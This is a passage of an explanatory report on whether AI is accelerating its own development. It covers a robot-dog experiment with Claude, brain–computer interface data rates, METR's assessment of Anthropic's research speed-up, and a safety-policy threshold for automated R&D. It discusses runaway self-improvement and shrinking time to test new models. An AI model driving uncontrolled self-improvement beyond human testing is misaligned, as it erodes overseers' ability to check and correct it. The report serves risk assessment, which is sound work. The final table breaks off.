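In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided some of its employees, none of them robotics experts, into a team that could use Claude and a team that could not. Each team had to connect to a robot dog's sensors, write software to control it, and get it to fetch a beach ball. At the time, people working with Claude did better than either people or Claude alone. The four programming tasks that both teams completed took 181 minutes with Claude and 361 without. Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, could not do the job alone and, like the team without Claude, had trouble even connecting to the robot.

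*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the tasks the following year with no human team. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the commands. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same four tasks in an average of under ten minutes, about 19 times as fast as the team that had used the older model. It also wrote about a tenth as much code.

The experiment had only one team of each kind and did not test people working with Opus 4.7. It therefore shows that Opus 4.7 alone beat people working with an older model, but not whether it would beat people working with Opus 4.7. However, there were only ten minutes of work to speed up on those four tasks, so a person could not have saved much time.

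People still had an advantage when they steered the robot with a hand controller. With some practice, they could nudge the ball gently back to the start, correcting the robot as the ball drifted. Claude's program got the robot behind the ball but then knocked the ball away, and the teams' programs had failed in the same way. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do so too, given more time and better supporting software.

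They see a sequence they already noticed in cybersecurity, in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models work largely by themselves. Chess went through much the same stages over decades. The robot tasks went from the first stage to the last in less than a year, though they were much narrower than a whole game, let alone a profession.

AI research has not reached the last stage. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. The models that Hong tested on real work also fell short. People evidently still add something, but neither result measures how much a person improves on the best model, or whether that contribution is shrinking.

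A trial could measure what people add to a model by giving the same research problem to people alone, to the model alone and to people using the model, and repeating this with each new model. The measure would be the gap between the results of people using the model and those of the model alone. It would have to account for everyone's time, because a person who makes the result slightly better but takes a week to do it could still slow the loop down. The problems would also have to get harder with each model, or the gap would close just because the task had become too easy, as in chess.

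If the gap never closed, Vinge's second route would stay separate from the first, but the work that still depended on people would limit how fast it could go, as it does in the growth models. Raising that limit without handing the work to machines would mean making people better at the work in every round. Engelbart tried to do this with weekly meetings, while the later trials gave people better software but didn't change the people themselves. Implanted devices are a more direct attempt to do that.

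## Measurements of brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine, or stimulates the brain with signals from a machine. Vinge estimated in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and that a link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second. He thought it would be far harder to add a channel alongside the brain's existing ones.

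Patients now have implants that help them in the way Vinge hoped. But an implant that replaces a lost voice only brings its user closer to ordinary human ability. Intelligence amplification would have to take people beyond that, which in Vinge's terms means a high-bandwidth connection in addition to the brain's existing pathways.

### From attempted speech to text

Brain cells signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A thin electrode inserted among the cells can detect the spikes of those nearest its tip. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses such electrodes in a man paralyzed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In the summer of 2023, surgeons placed four small silicon chips, with 64 electrodes each, in the part of his brain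 that controls the muscles of speech. Wires connect the chips to sockets on his skull, where his carers plug in the computers.

The system produces text like this:

1. The man tries to say a sentence. He can't speak clearly, but the cells that would direct his mouth still fire.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, a computer measures how many spikes each electrode has detected and how strong its signal is. With 256 electrodes, this gives 512 numbers.
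3. A neural network trained on his earlier sentences converts the numbers into probabilities for each of the 39 sounds of American English.
4. Language models find the likeliest sequence of words, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his former voice can read them aloud.

To move a cursor, he imagines moving his hand. A second decoder turns the activity into a direction and speed, and a third detects clicks. The electrodes are in the speech area, yet cursor control works about as well as it does for people with electrodes in the hand area. This fits Vinge's guess that a slow link might not need precisely placed electrodes. Flexible learning may not be the reason, though, because the speech area also carries signals about hand movements.

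This system decodes attempted movements, so the user still has to compose each sentence and then try to say it.

### The best rates so far

The man with ALS used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with 6 or 7 using a head-operated mouse or an expert interpreter. He rated 53 percent of the sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13 percent, and rated 26 percent as mostly right. When Card and colleagues gave him sentences to repeat, the system got more than 99 percent of the words right at 31 words per minute when he used his voice, and 96.5 percent right at 50 words per minute when he mouthed them silently.

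Other speech implants have been faster. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that a woman with severe paralysis reached a median of 78 words per minute in 2023, but a quarter of the words were wrong. In October 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced that one participant had reached 75 words per minute with 5.8 percent of words wrong in the first week of use. If confirmed, this is the best combination of speed and accuracy so far. But *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, pointed out that the company had published no full paper and had not said what task the participant performed. The task matters because set sentences are easier to decode than free conversation, as they were for the man with ALS.

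Typing implants are slower but accurate. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues decoded the finger movements that two paralyzed people attempted on an imaginary keyboard. One reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong. The other reached 47 characters per minute, according to Nature Asia. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the faster participant started at 30 to 40 characters per minute and sped up with practice while the decoder's design stayed the same. Some of the improvement therefore came from the participant.

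Researchers measure cursor control by how quickly and accurately a user can select squares on a grid. On a grid of 196 small squares, the man with ALS reached 2.9 bits per second with his implant and 0.8 with an eye tracker, a camera that needs no surgery. With 36 larger squares, he reached 1.7 with the implant and 2.6 with the eye tracker. His implant was therefore better for precise work, but the eye tracker was better for large buttons.

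All these rates come from very few people, so nobody yet knows how typical the best users are. A March 2025 review, *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, found 15 studies of implants that record from inside the brain's outer layer, covering 29 cases in total.

Durability seems to have improved. More than 90 percent of the electrodes on each of the man's four chips still detected spikes after 19 months. However, his system is bulky, and carers have to connect it every day because its wires pass through the skin. Paradromics (2026), another implant company, reported in September that the first participant with its fully implanted device had spoken with her grandchildren by phone. In October it announced more than four years of stable recordings in two sheep.

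Methods that need no surgery are less accurate. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* that researchers at Meta decoded sentences from magnetic scans of healthy volunteers with an average of 29 percent of characters wrong. The volunteers were typing memorized sentences during the scans, so an ordinary keyboard would have produced the same text with far fewer errors.

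### From words per minute to bits per second

To compare these rates with Vinge's figures, one has to convert words into bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, assume that a word has five characters and that each character carries about one bit. One bit seems low for an alphabet of 26 letters, but English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. For the man with ALS, the calculation is:

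56 words per minute ÷ 60 × 5 characters × 1 bit = 4.7 bits per second

The table applies the same conversion to the other rates. The average for keyboard typing comes from a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, which The New York Times (2024) cites. The figures for smartphones and conversation come from a 2025 review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

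| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second, ignoring errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, faster of two users | 22 | 1.6 percent | 1.8 |
| Smartphone typing | 36 | | 3.0 |
| Keyboard typing, average | 51 | | 4.3 |
| Speech implant, daily use at home | 56 | varied | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, Neuralink's first week | 75 | 5.8 percent | 6.3 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 78 | 25 percent | 6.5 |
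| Keyboard typing, expert | 120 | | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | | 13.3 |

Speech implants are now at least as fast as an average typist, but at most half as fast as conversation. The 2023 implant produced 78 words a minute, but about a quarter of them were wrong. That left about 59 correct words a minute, and a listener could not always tell which ones were correct.

By this measure, Vinge's 100 bits per second would be 1,200 words per minute, which nobody could say or follow. He was probably counting about eight bits per character of stored text, as computer engineers usually do. By that count, 100 bits per second is 150 words per minute, close to ordinary conversation, and 56 words per minute is about 37 bits per second. By either count, patients benefited well before the technology reached the rate he named.

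### Ten bits per second

Faster implants would help patients, but healthy people may have little use for them if their thinking is no faster than their fingers. Zheng and Meister argue that human behavior carries only about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. An expert typist produces 10. To check whether the fingers set this limit, Zheng and Meister looked at a contest in which players study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder took in the arrangement in 5.5 seconds with hardly any movement, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The best rate for memorizing strings of ones and zeros is about 5 bits per second, and the best for memorizing a deck of cards is about 18.

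The senses collect far more information than the brain uses. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million. The brain uses roughly one bit in every hundred million it receives. Zheng and Meister call this ratio perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

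If Zheng and Meister are right, a link carrying a million bits per second would do little for a healthy person, because the optic nerve may already carry a hundred times as much and people act on almost none of it. Musk has said he founded Neuralink because fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes it had, so he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

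The figure of 10 bits per second is only approximate. Zheng and Meister's list of measurements includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognizing objects, and 39 for speech in a study of 17 languages. This spread hardly affects a puzzle about a ratio of a hundred million. It matters more for implant design, because a user would notice the difference between communicating at 10 bits per second and at 40.

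Critics also say that the measure leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second if 14 major joint groups can each take ten positions and the body updates them ten times a second. This treats every position as independent, but joints move together and mostly continue what they were doing, so the true figure must be lower. Sauerbrei also found the argument for a low rate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which matter most for research.

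Paradromics also objects to experiments in which people only say whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. The answer carries one bit, but the viewer has seen a whole scene and could have answered many other questions about it. This is a fair criticism of those experiments, but it applies less to the memory contests, where competitors try to memorize as much as they can and still manage only 5 to 18 bits per second.

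A harder objection is that all these measurements depend on what people eventually do with their bodies, so they could miss a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, accepts that such a stream may exist but doubts that an implant could simply transmit it. A word may be active in the brain because someone is about to say it, has just read it, or has decided against it. The user therefore has to confirm what the decoder finds, and the more it finds, the more there is to confirm. Jiang expects better implants to bring real gains that shrink as capacity grows.

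### The cost of a slow link

The case for a faster link does not depend on a hidden stream of thought. An older paper, *Brain Computer Symbiosis*, compares a person and a computer to a factory whose slowest operation limits its total output, and argues that communication is the slowest operation. The same reasoning appears in the growth models, where the work left to people limits the gain from faster machines. The argument holds for a paralyzed person who needs a minute to write six words.

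Research is different, because reaching a decision usually takes much longer than communicating it. Suppose a scientist has to choose one of a thousand possible experiments. Naming the choice takes 10 bits, since 2^10 is about a thousand, which is one second at Zheng and Meister's rate. Making a good choice may take a month, and a link a thousand times as fast would shorten the whole process by less than a second.

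A fast link could still help with work in which people and computers constantly exchange information, such as adjusting a complicated design while watching a simulation. But faster communication would not help someone work out what to try next.

### Putting information into the brain

A link that improved thinking would probably have to write to the brain as well as read from it. An electrode writes by stimulating the brain with a small current, which makes the cells around it fire. If those cells are in the part of the brain that handles touch, the person feels something, often as if it were happening to the hand. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) describes an implant that restored both to one person paralyzed in all four limbs. Speech implants do not stimulate the brain, so their users get the results through their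 eyes and ears.

Restoring vision has been much harder. Zheng and Meister reported in 2024 that after decades of work on electrodes that stimulate the retina, all the recipients were still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. They suggest having a computer describe the scene aloud instead, because people use so little of what they see.

Restoring a sensation is also much easier than supplying an idea. The brain already has cells for touch on each finger, and an electrode only has to activate them. Nobody knows which cells to activate, or how to change their connections, to make someone suddenly understand a theorem. Jiang considers the somewhat easier case of physical skills. Copying brain activity from one pianist to another would fail unless the activity also suited the second pianist's hands, muscles and past practice. He thinks stimulation might speed up learning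 but would not replace it. He leaves open whether a device could ever transmit pure knowledge.

Even if a human brain could develop around implanted electrodes, as Vinge suggested, each generation would need years to mature before it could contribute to the next.

### What a runaway would need

No study has shown that a brain–computer interface makes healthy people better at research. The implants have gone to people with serious disabilities, and the studies measured how well they could communicate, move or feel. The man with ALS has kept a full-time job, which shows that an implant can preserve someone's ability to work, but not that it can improve their thinking.

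In 2010 Vinge described one way brain–computer interfaces might contribute to runaway superhuman intelligence, borrowing an idea from the writer David Brin. Computers would act as an extra outer layer of the brain and supply processing power, while the biological part supplied desires and goals. But stating a goal takes few bits, and people already do it with a keyboard. An implant would add something only if the computer's work became part of the person's own understanding, which nobody can yet make happen.

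The improved people would also have to design better links quickly. The man with ALS had his operation in 2023. For the first nine months he could use the system only when a researcher was present, until the trial's permission changed to let his carers set it up. The results appeared in June 2026, about three years after the surgery. Neuralink's trial will follow about six participants, and its main measure is harm from the device or the surgery within 12 months of implantation. Developers can start on the next device before a trial ends, but they can't learn whether an implant improves its users' research until those users have recovered, practiced and done some research with it.

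If each cycle took three years, the 18-fold amplification that took five years in the example from Burtsev's model would take 30 years. AI designers might shorten the design stage, but each cycle would still include surgery, recovery and a year of safety checks.

Software can improve faster because it needs no new operation. About 600 days after the surgery, Card and colleagues replaced the speech decoder with a more accurate one that took about a day to train on a single graphics chip. The system also contains a small feedback loop, since sentences that the man confirmed as correct became training data for later versions. This loop can't run away, because it can only remove the decoder's mistakes. Once none remain, the rate depends on how fast the man tries to speak. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute during the study, mainly when he stopped using his voice and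 began mouthing the words.

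## Observations from inside AI companies

As soon as staff at an AI company have access to a new model, they can use it to help develop the next one. This requires no surgery or months of recovery, and the leading companies already do it every day. They publish some figures about it, and in 2026 an outside group spent eleven weeks examining the practice at Anthropic.

### Eight times as much code

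In a mid-2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic described how its use of AI had changed. From 2023 to 2025, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their own files. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. Agents now also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, which Anthropic did not date, agents would build and train new models themselves.

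Anthropic also reported that its average contributor merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The increase had been 2.5 times at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what this meant for research, in a note that some colleagues disagreed with. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI gave no help with the other half, and that a line of new code was worth as much as a line of old code. In the simplest economic model, the uplift is then:

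researcher uplift = *M*^β

Here *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. If *M* is 8 and β is 0.5, researchers get about 2.8 times as much done.

Kwa's estimate of the uplift hardly depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another, although the results of the growth models depended heavily on it. If extra code is a poor replacement for other work (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), researchers with better coding tools would spend less time coding and more on other work. The amount of code could then rise eightfold only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast. If extra code is a good replacement (an elasticity of 2), researchers would spend most of their time coding, and the same rise would require AI to make coding only about five times as fast. The uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

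With fixed proportions, the amount of code could never have more than doubled, because researchers would have had no use for more. An eightfold rise is therefore some evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck, if researchers needed the code they wrote.

Anthropic's programmers probably did not need some of this code. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code for the same task is now 1.83 times as long as it used to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa's estimate drops to between 1.8 and 2.1 after also allowing for AI being less help with the most important code. People with AI also write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Kwa's best guess for the uplift from coding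 agents is about 2.5.

A company whose researchers work 2.5 times as fast does not progress 2.5 times as fast, because its experiments still need chips. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

speed of research ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If the number of chips stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 is needed to double its speed. Anthropic had said in April that AI was still "well short of" doubling its pace of progress, which is consistent with Kwa's figure for researchers.

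"Uplift" here means speeding up everything a researcher does, including meetings and thinking. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt pointed out that if the fourfold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff were real, Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its technical employees each did four hours of work in every hour. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely.

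### What Anthropic told the public

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development to be very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

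By the next report, in August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. It now rated the risk from automated research as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic held this view with less conviction than before because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure how much they were improving.

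METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

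Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of research speed, but no measurement of that speed is precise enough to tell 1.97 times from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

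The review was part of a larger investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

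Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected, including scores for Anthropic's unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to say where removals affected its findings. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to keep out details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

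### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a person can grade against a clear standard. The evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

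| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence Anthropic redacted | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts only for errors in each model's score. An index combines easy and hard tests, so it also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption can lower the estimate to 1.1 or raise it to 2.9, and METR says most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

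METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic also improved rather slowly for a while before late 2025, which makes the pace since then look faster.

Including the unreleased models makes the change look more lasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with the same trend before and after. The internal models make that harder to argue. Adding them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

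But a faster trend can have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI analyzed an earlier acceleration and found that models trained to reason at length before answering had improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of ability. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers had changed several things within a few months, including how much computing power their models used to answer a question, so Epoch AI could not isolate the cause.

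METR was confident that training compute did not explain the new pace, because it had not grown fast enough. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. This figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic removed much of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to write, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

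### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubled pace to how much AI must be helping each researcher. Each step needs an assumption:

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** A model's ability depends on its training compute and on how well its algorithms use that compute. Cotra assumes that AI speeds up only the algorithms. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so the algorithms have to more than double their pace for the total to double. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
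2. **From algorithms to labor.** Better algorithms come from researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that AI speeds up only the labor. Progress then rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while human staff grow at about their old rate. Cotra assumes that AI has to make up the difference, so holding the doubled pace takes more and more help. After several months of this, she thinks the uplift may be about 10.

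The contributions of algorithms and training compute to growth add together, so if each used to supply half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they have to improve only 2.5 times as fast.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Such an uplift would be worth far more than ten times the staff, because ten people get in each other's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research tenfold by hiring any number of people.

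The result is very sensitive to its starting point, because the second step squares the result of the first. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, algorithms have to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labor has to increase by a factor of only about 2.6 to 3.2. Cotra describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain, though she notes that it is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal polls in October, staff used emoji reactions in a chat program to report that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

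### The chips behind the experiments

Cotra's second step leaves out the possibility that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips for running experiments. If AI makes it quick to write an experiment, those chips become more valuable, and a sensible company would provide more of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably did this and that METR's 80 percent therefore overstates AI's contribution.

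Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the company gives them *K* times as much experiment compute. Progress then speeds up by:

*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

Measured in logarithms, labor accounts for 55 percent of this gain and compute for 45 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that applying this split to METR's 80 percent reduces AI's share to 44 percent and assigns 36 percent to experiment compute, with the remaining 20 percent unexplained.

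The same reasoning changes Cotra's result. If experiment compute rises in step with labor, the speedup doesn't need to be squared, so improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast requires only 2 to 3 times as much labor. That is well below what the staff polls suggest but close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5, although Kwa's data are from several months earlier and cover only coding.

Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experiment compute and infers that it increased from what a well-run company would do, with some support from METR's interviews. One researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" to see which worked, and another said that they were limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but this does not rule out experiment compute.

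Tadepalli's main simplification is to assume that extra chips all cost the same. A company has to buy them or divert them from training or paying customers, and each further batch may cost it more. If the cost rises steeply, the company adds fewer chips and AI's share is larger. By Tadepalli's calculation, that share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips. But AI's share would be 80 percent only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be shocked if it were that slow.

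METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips only because AI had made them more productive, AI could be said to have caused the gain from the chips as well. Separating the two gains, as Tadepalli does, is more useful for assessing a runaway, because the gain from additional chips ends when the company can no longer buy them or take them from other uses.

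Figures for how a company divides its chips between experiments, training and customers would do much to settle this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed to publish such figures, along with the share of research that AI carries out and how well people oversee the company's agents. It included a first set of its own numbers and said it planned to give outside evaluators from several organizations lasting access to its internal data.

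### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's safety policy defines a point at which AI has "dramatically accelerated" the company's progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches that point when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

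In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A few days later, Cotra read METR's assessment and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

METR's figures are consistent with both positions. The policy's baseline is the fastest earlier rate, whereas METR's is a 19-month average that includes Anthropic's slow stretch, so a doubling by METR's measure could be less than a doubling under the policy. The result also depends on how much of the increase came from AI. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have brought the pace to 1.8 times the old one, or to about 1.4 times with Tadepalli's 44 percent.

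It is useful for a company to be able to judge a threshold met based on what it expects, before measurements confirm it, because safety measures take time to prepare and measurements arrive late. METR's data ended in October, when Anthropic's staff were already working with models that the public had not seen.

### Why a doubled pace is not yet a runaway

A runaway would have to continue without further growth in chips, money or staff, and at Anthropic all three were still growing. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, that raises total research input about 1.6-fold a year with no help from AI. The money for more chips was growing too. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in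 2026.

If Anthropic's supply of chips stopped growing now, research labor in Greenblatt's formula would have to grow by an extra factor of about 2.5 every year just to replace the lost growth in experiment compute. AI would have to provide nearly all of that extra labor while running on a fixed stock of chips. Training compute would also stop growing, so all further progress would have to come from better algorithms. Nobody has observed whether AI could do this, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated from earlier data that the loop was still too weak.

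Jones's equation gives another reason for caution. If AI made researchers ten times as productive once and then stopped improving, progress would speed up, but researchers would use up the easy ideas faster and the pace would drift back towards its old rate. Keeping the pace doubled would require research effort to grow about twice as fast as it used to, year after year. A runaway would require still faster growth, because the pace would have to keep rising. METR's main result compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average since, so it measures a single change, which does not show that another will follow.

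METR's data does not show whether the loop will run away or fade, because it covers only about a year, and in the growth models the two outcomes look almost the same for the first year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, a finding that Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Tadepalli accepts this for experiment compute but thinks the reason is that Anthropic can keep adding chips. If so, the finding is little evidence about how a loop would behave with a fixed supply of chips.

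Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The pace observed so far is about two years of earlier progress in one year. If that pace doubled every year, the next two years would bring four and then eight years' worth. Vinge would have called that a soft takeoff at first, but people would have less time to test each new generation of models than they had for the last.

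### Part person, part machine

The loop at Anthropic falls somewhere between Vinge's two routes. According to Brinsa, METR mainly describes AI helping people do research, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. People still supply many of the ideas and judge the results, as in intelligence amplification. But it is the model that improves from one round to the next, and the researchers gain only by having a better tool.

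The size of the uplift indicates roughly how much of the work AI already does. Under the formula in the growth models, a tenfold uplift is possible only if people still have to do at most a tenth of the tasks (with fixed proportions) or about a third (with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). For Kwa's 2.5-fold uplift, those limits are 40 and 63 percent. If Cotra is right about the tenfold uplift, Anthropic's research is therefore already far along Vinge's AI route, while Kwa's estimate is compatible with people still doing more than half the work.

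## Surveys and forecasts

Anthropic's polls of its staff measure how much faster they believe AI makes them. Other surveys collect forecasts of what AI will do and when. Both rely on judgment, so it matters how well people judge their own speed and how earlier forecasts turned out.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including academics, software engineers, researchers and founders. It asked them separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth to them and their team because of AI). The median reported gain was threefold for speed and, depending on how METR worded the question, between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

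Speedup and added value differ because AI makes some unimportant tasks much faster. In one of METR's examples, someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the rest of the week goes at the usual pace, the average speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. But if the website is a minor extra that nobody would have built by hand, the week's work is worth hardly more than before. Value is the better guide to the feedback loop, since researchers who make four times as many charts do not improve the next model four times as fast.

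Respondents did not seem to have a firm figure in mind. METR asked how many months they would have needed without AI to match the value of last month's work, and what fraction of that value they would have produced in one month without AI. The two answers should agree, because someone who would produce half as much in a month would need two months to produce the same amount, but they differed noticeably.

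Respondents later estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Around that time, the programmers in METR's trial wrongly believed that AI was saving them time. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so they could still have been right. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

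METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the trial, which may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. The sample may also have favored enthusiasts, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part.

METR (2026) tried to avoid relying on workers' impressions. An AI model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff had spent. This method replaces a worker's guess with a model's, and it covers only tasks that people chose to give to a coding agent, which are probably the ones where AI helps most.

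### Anthropic's rising estimates

Anthropic's employees have reported rapidly growing productivity gains. In a 2025 company survey, they said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work and felt 50 percent more productive. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes the figures for heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, and Kwa gives the figure for March 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
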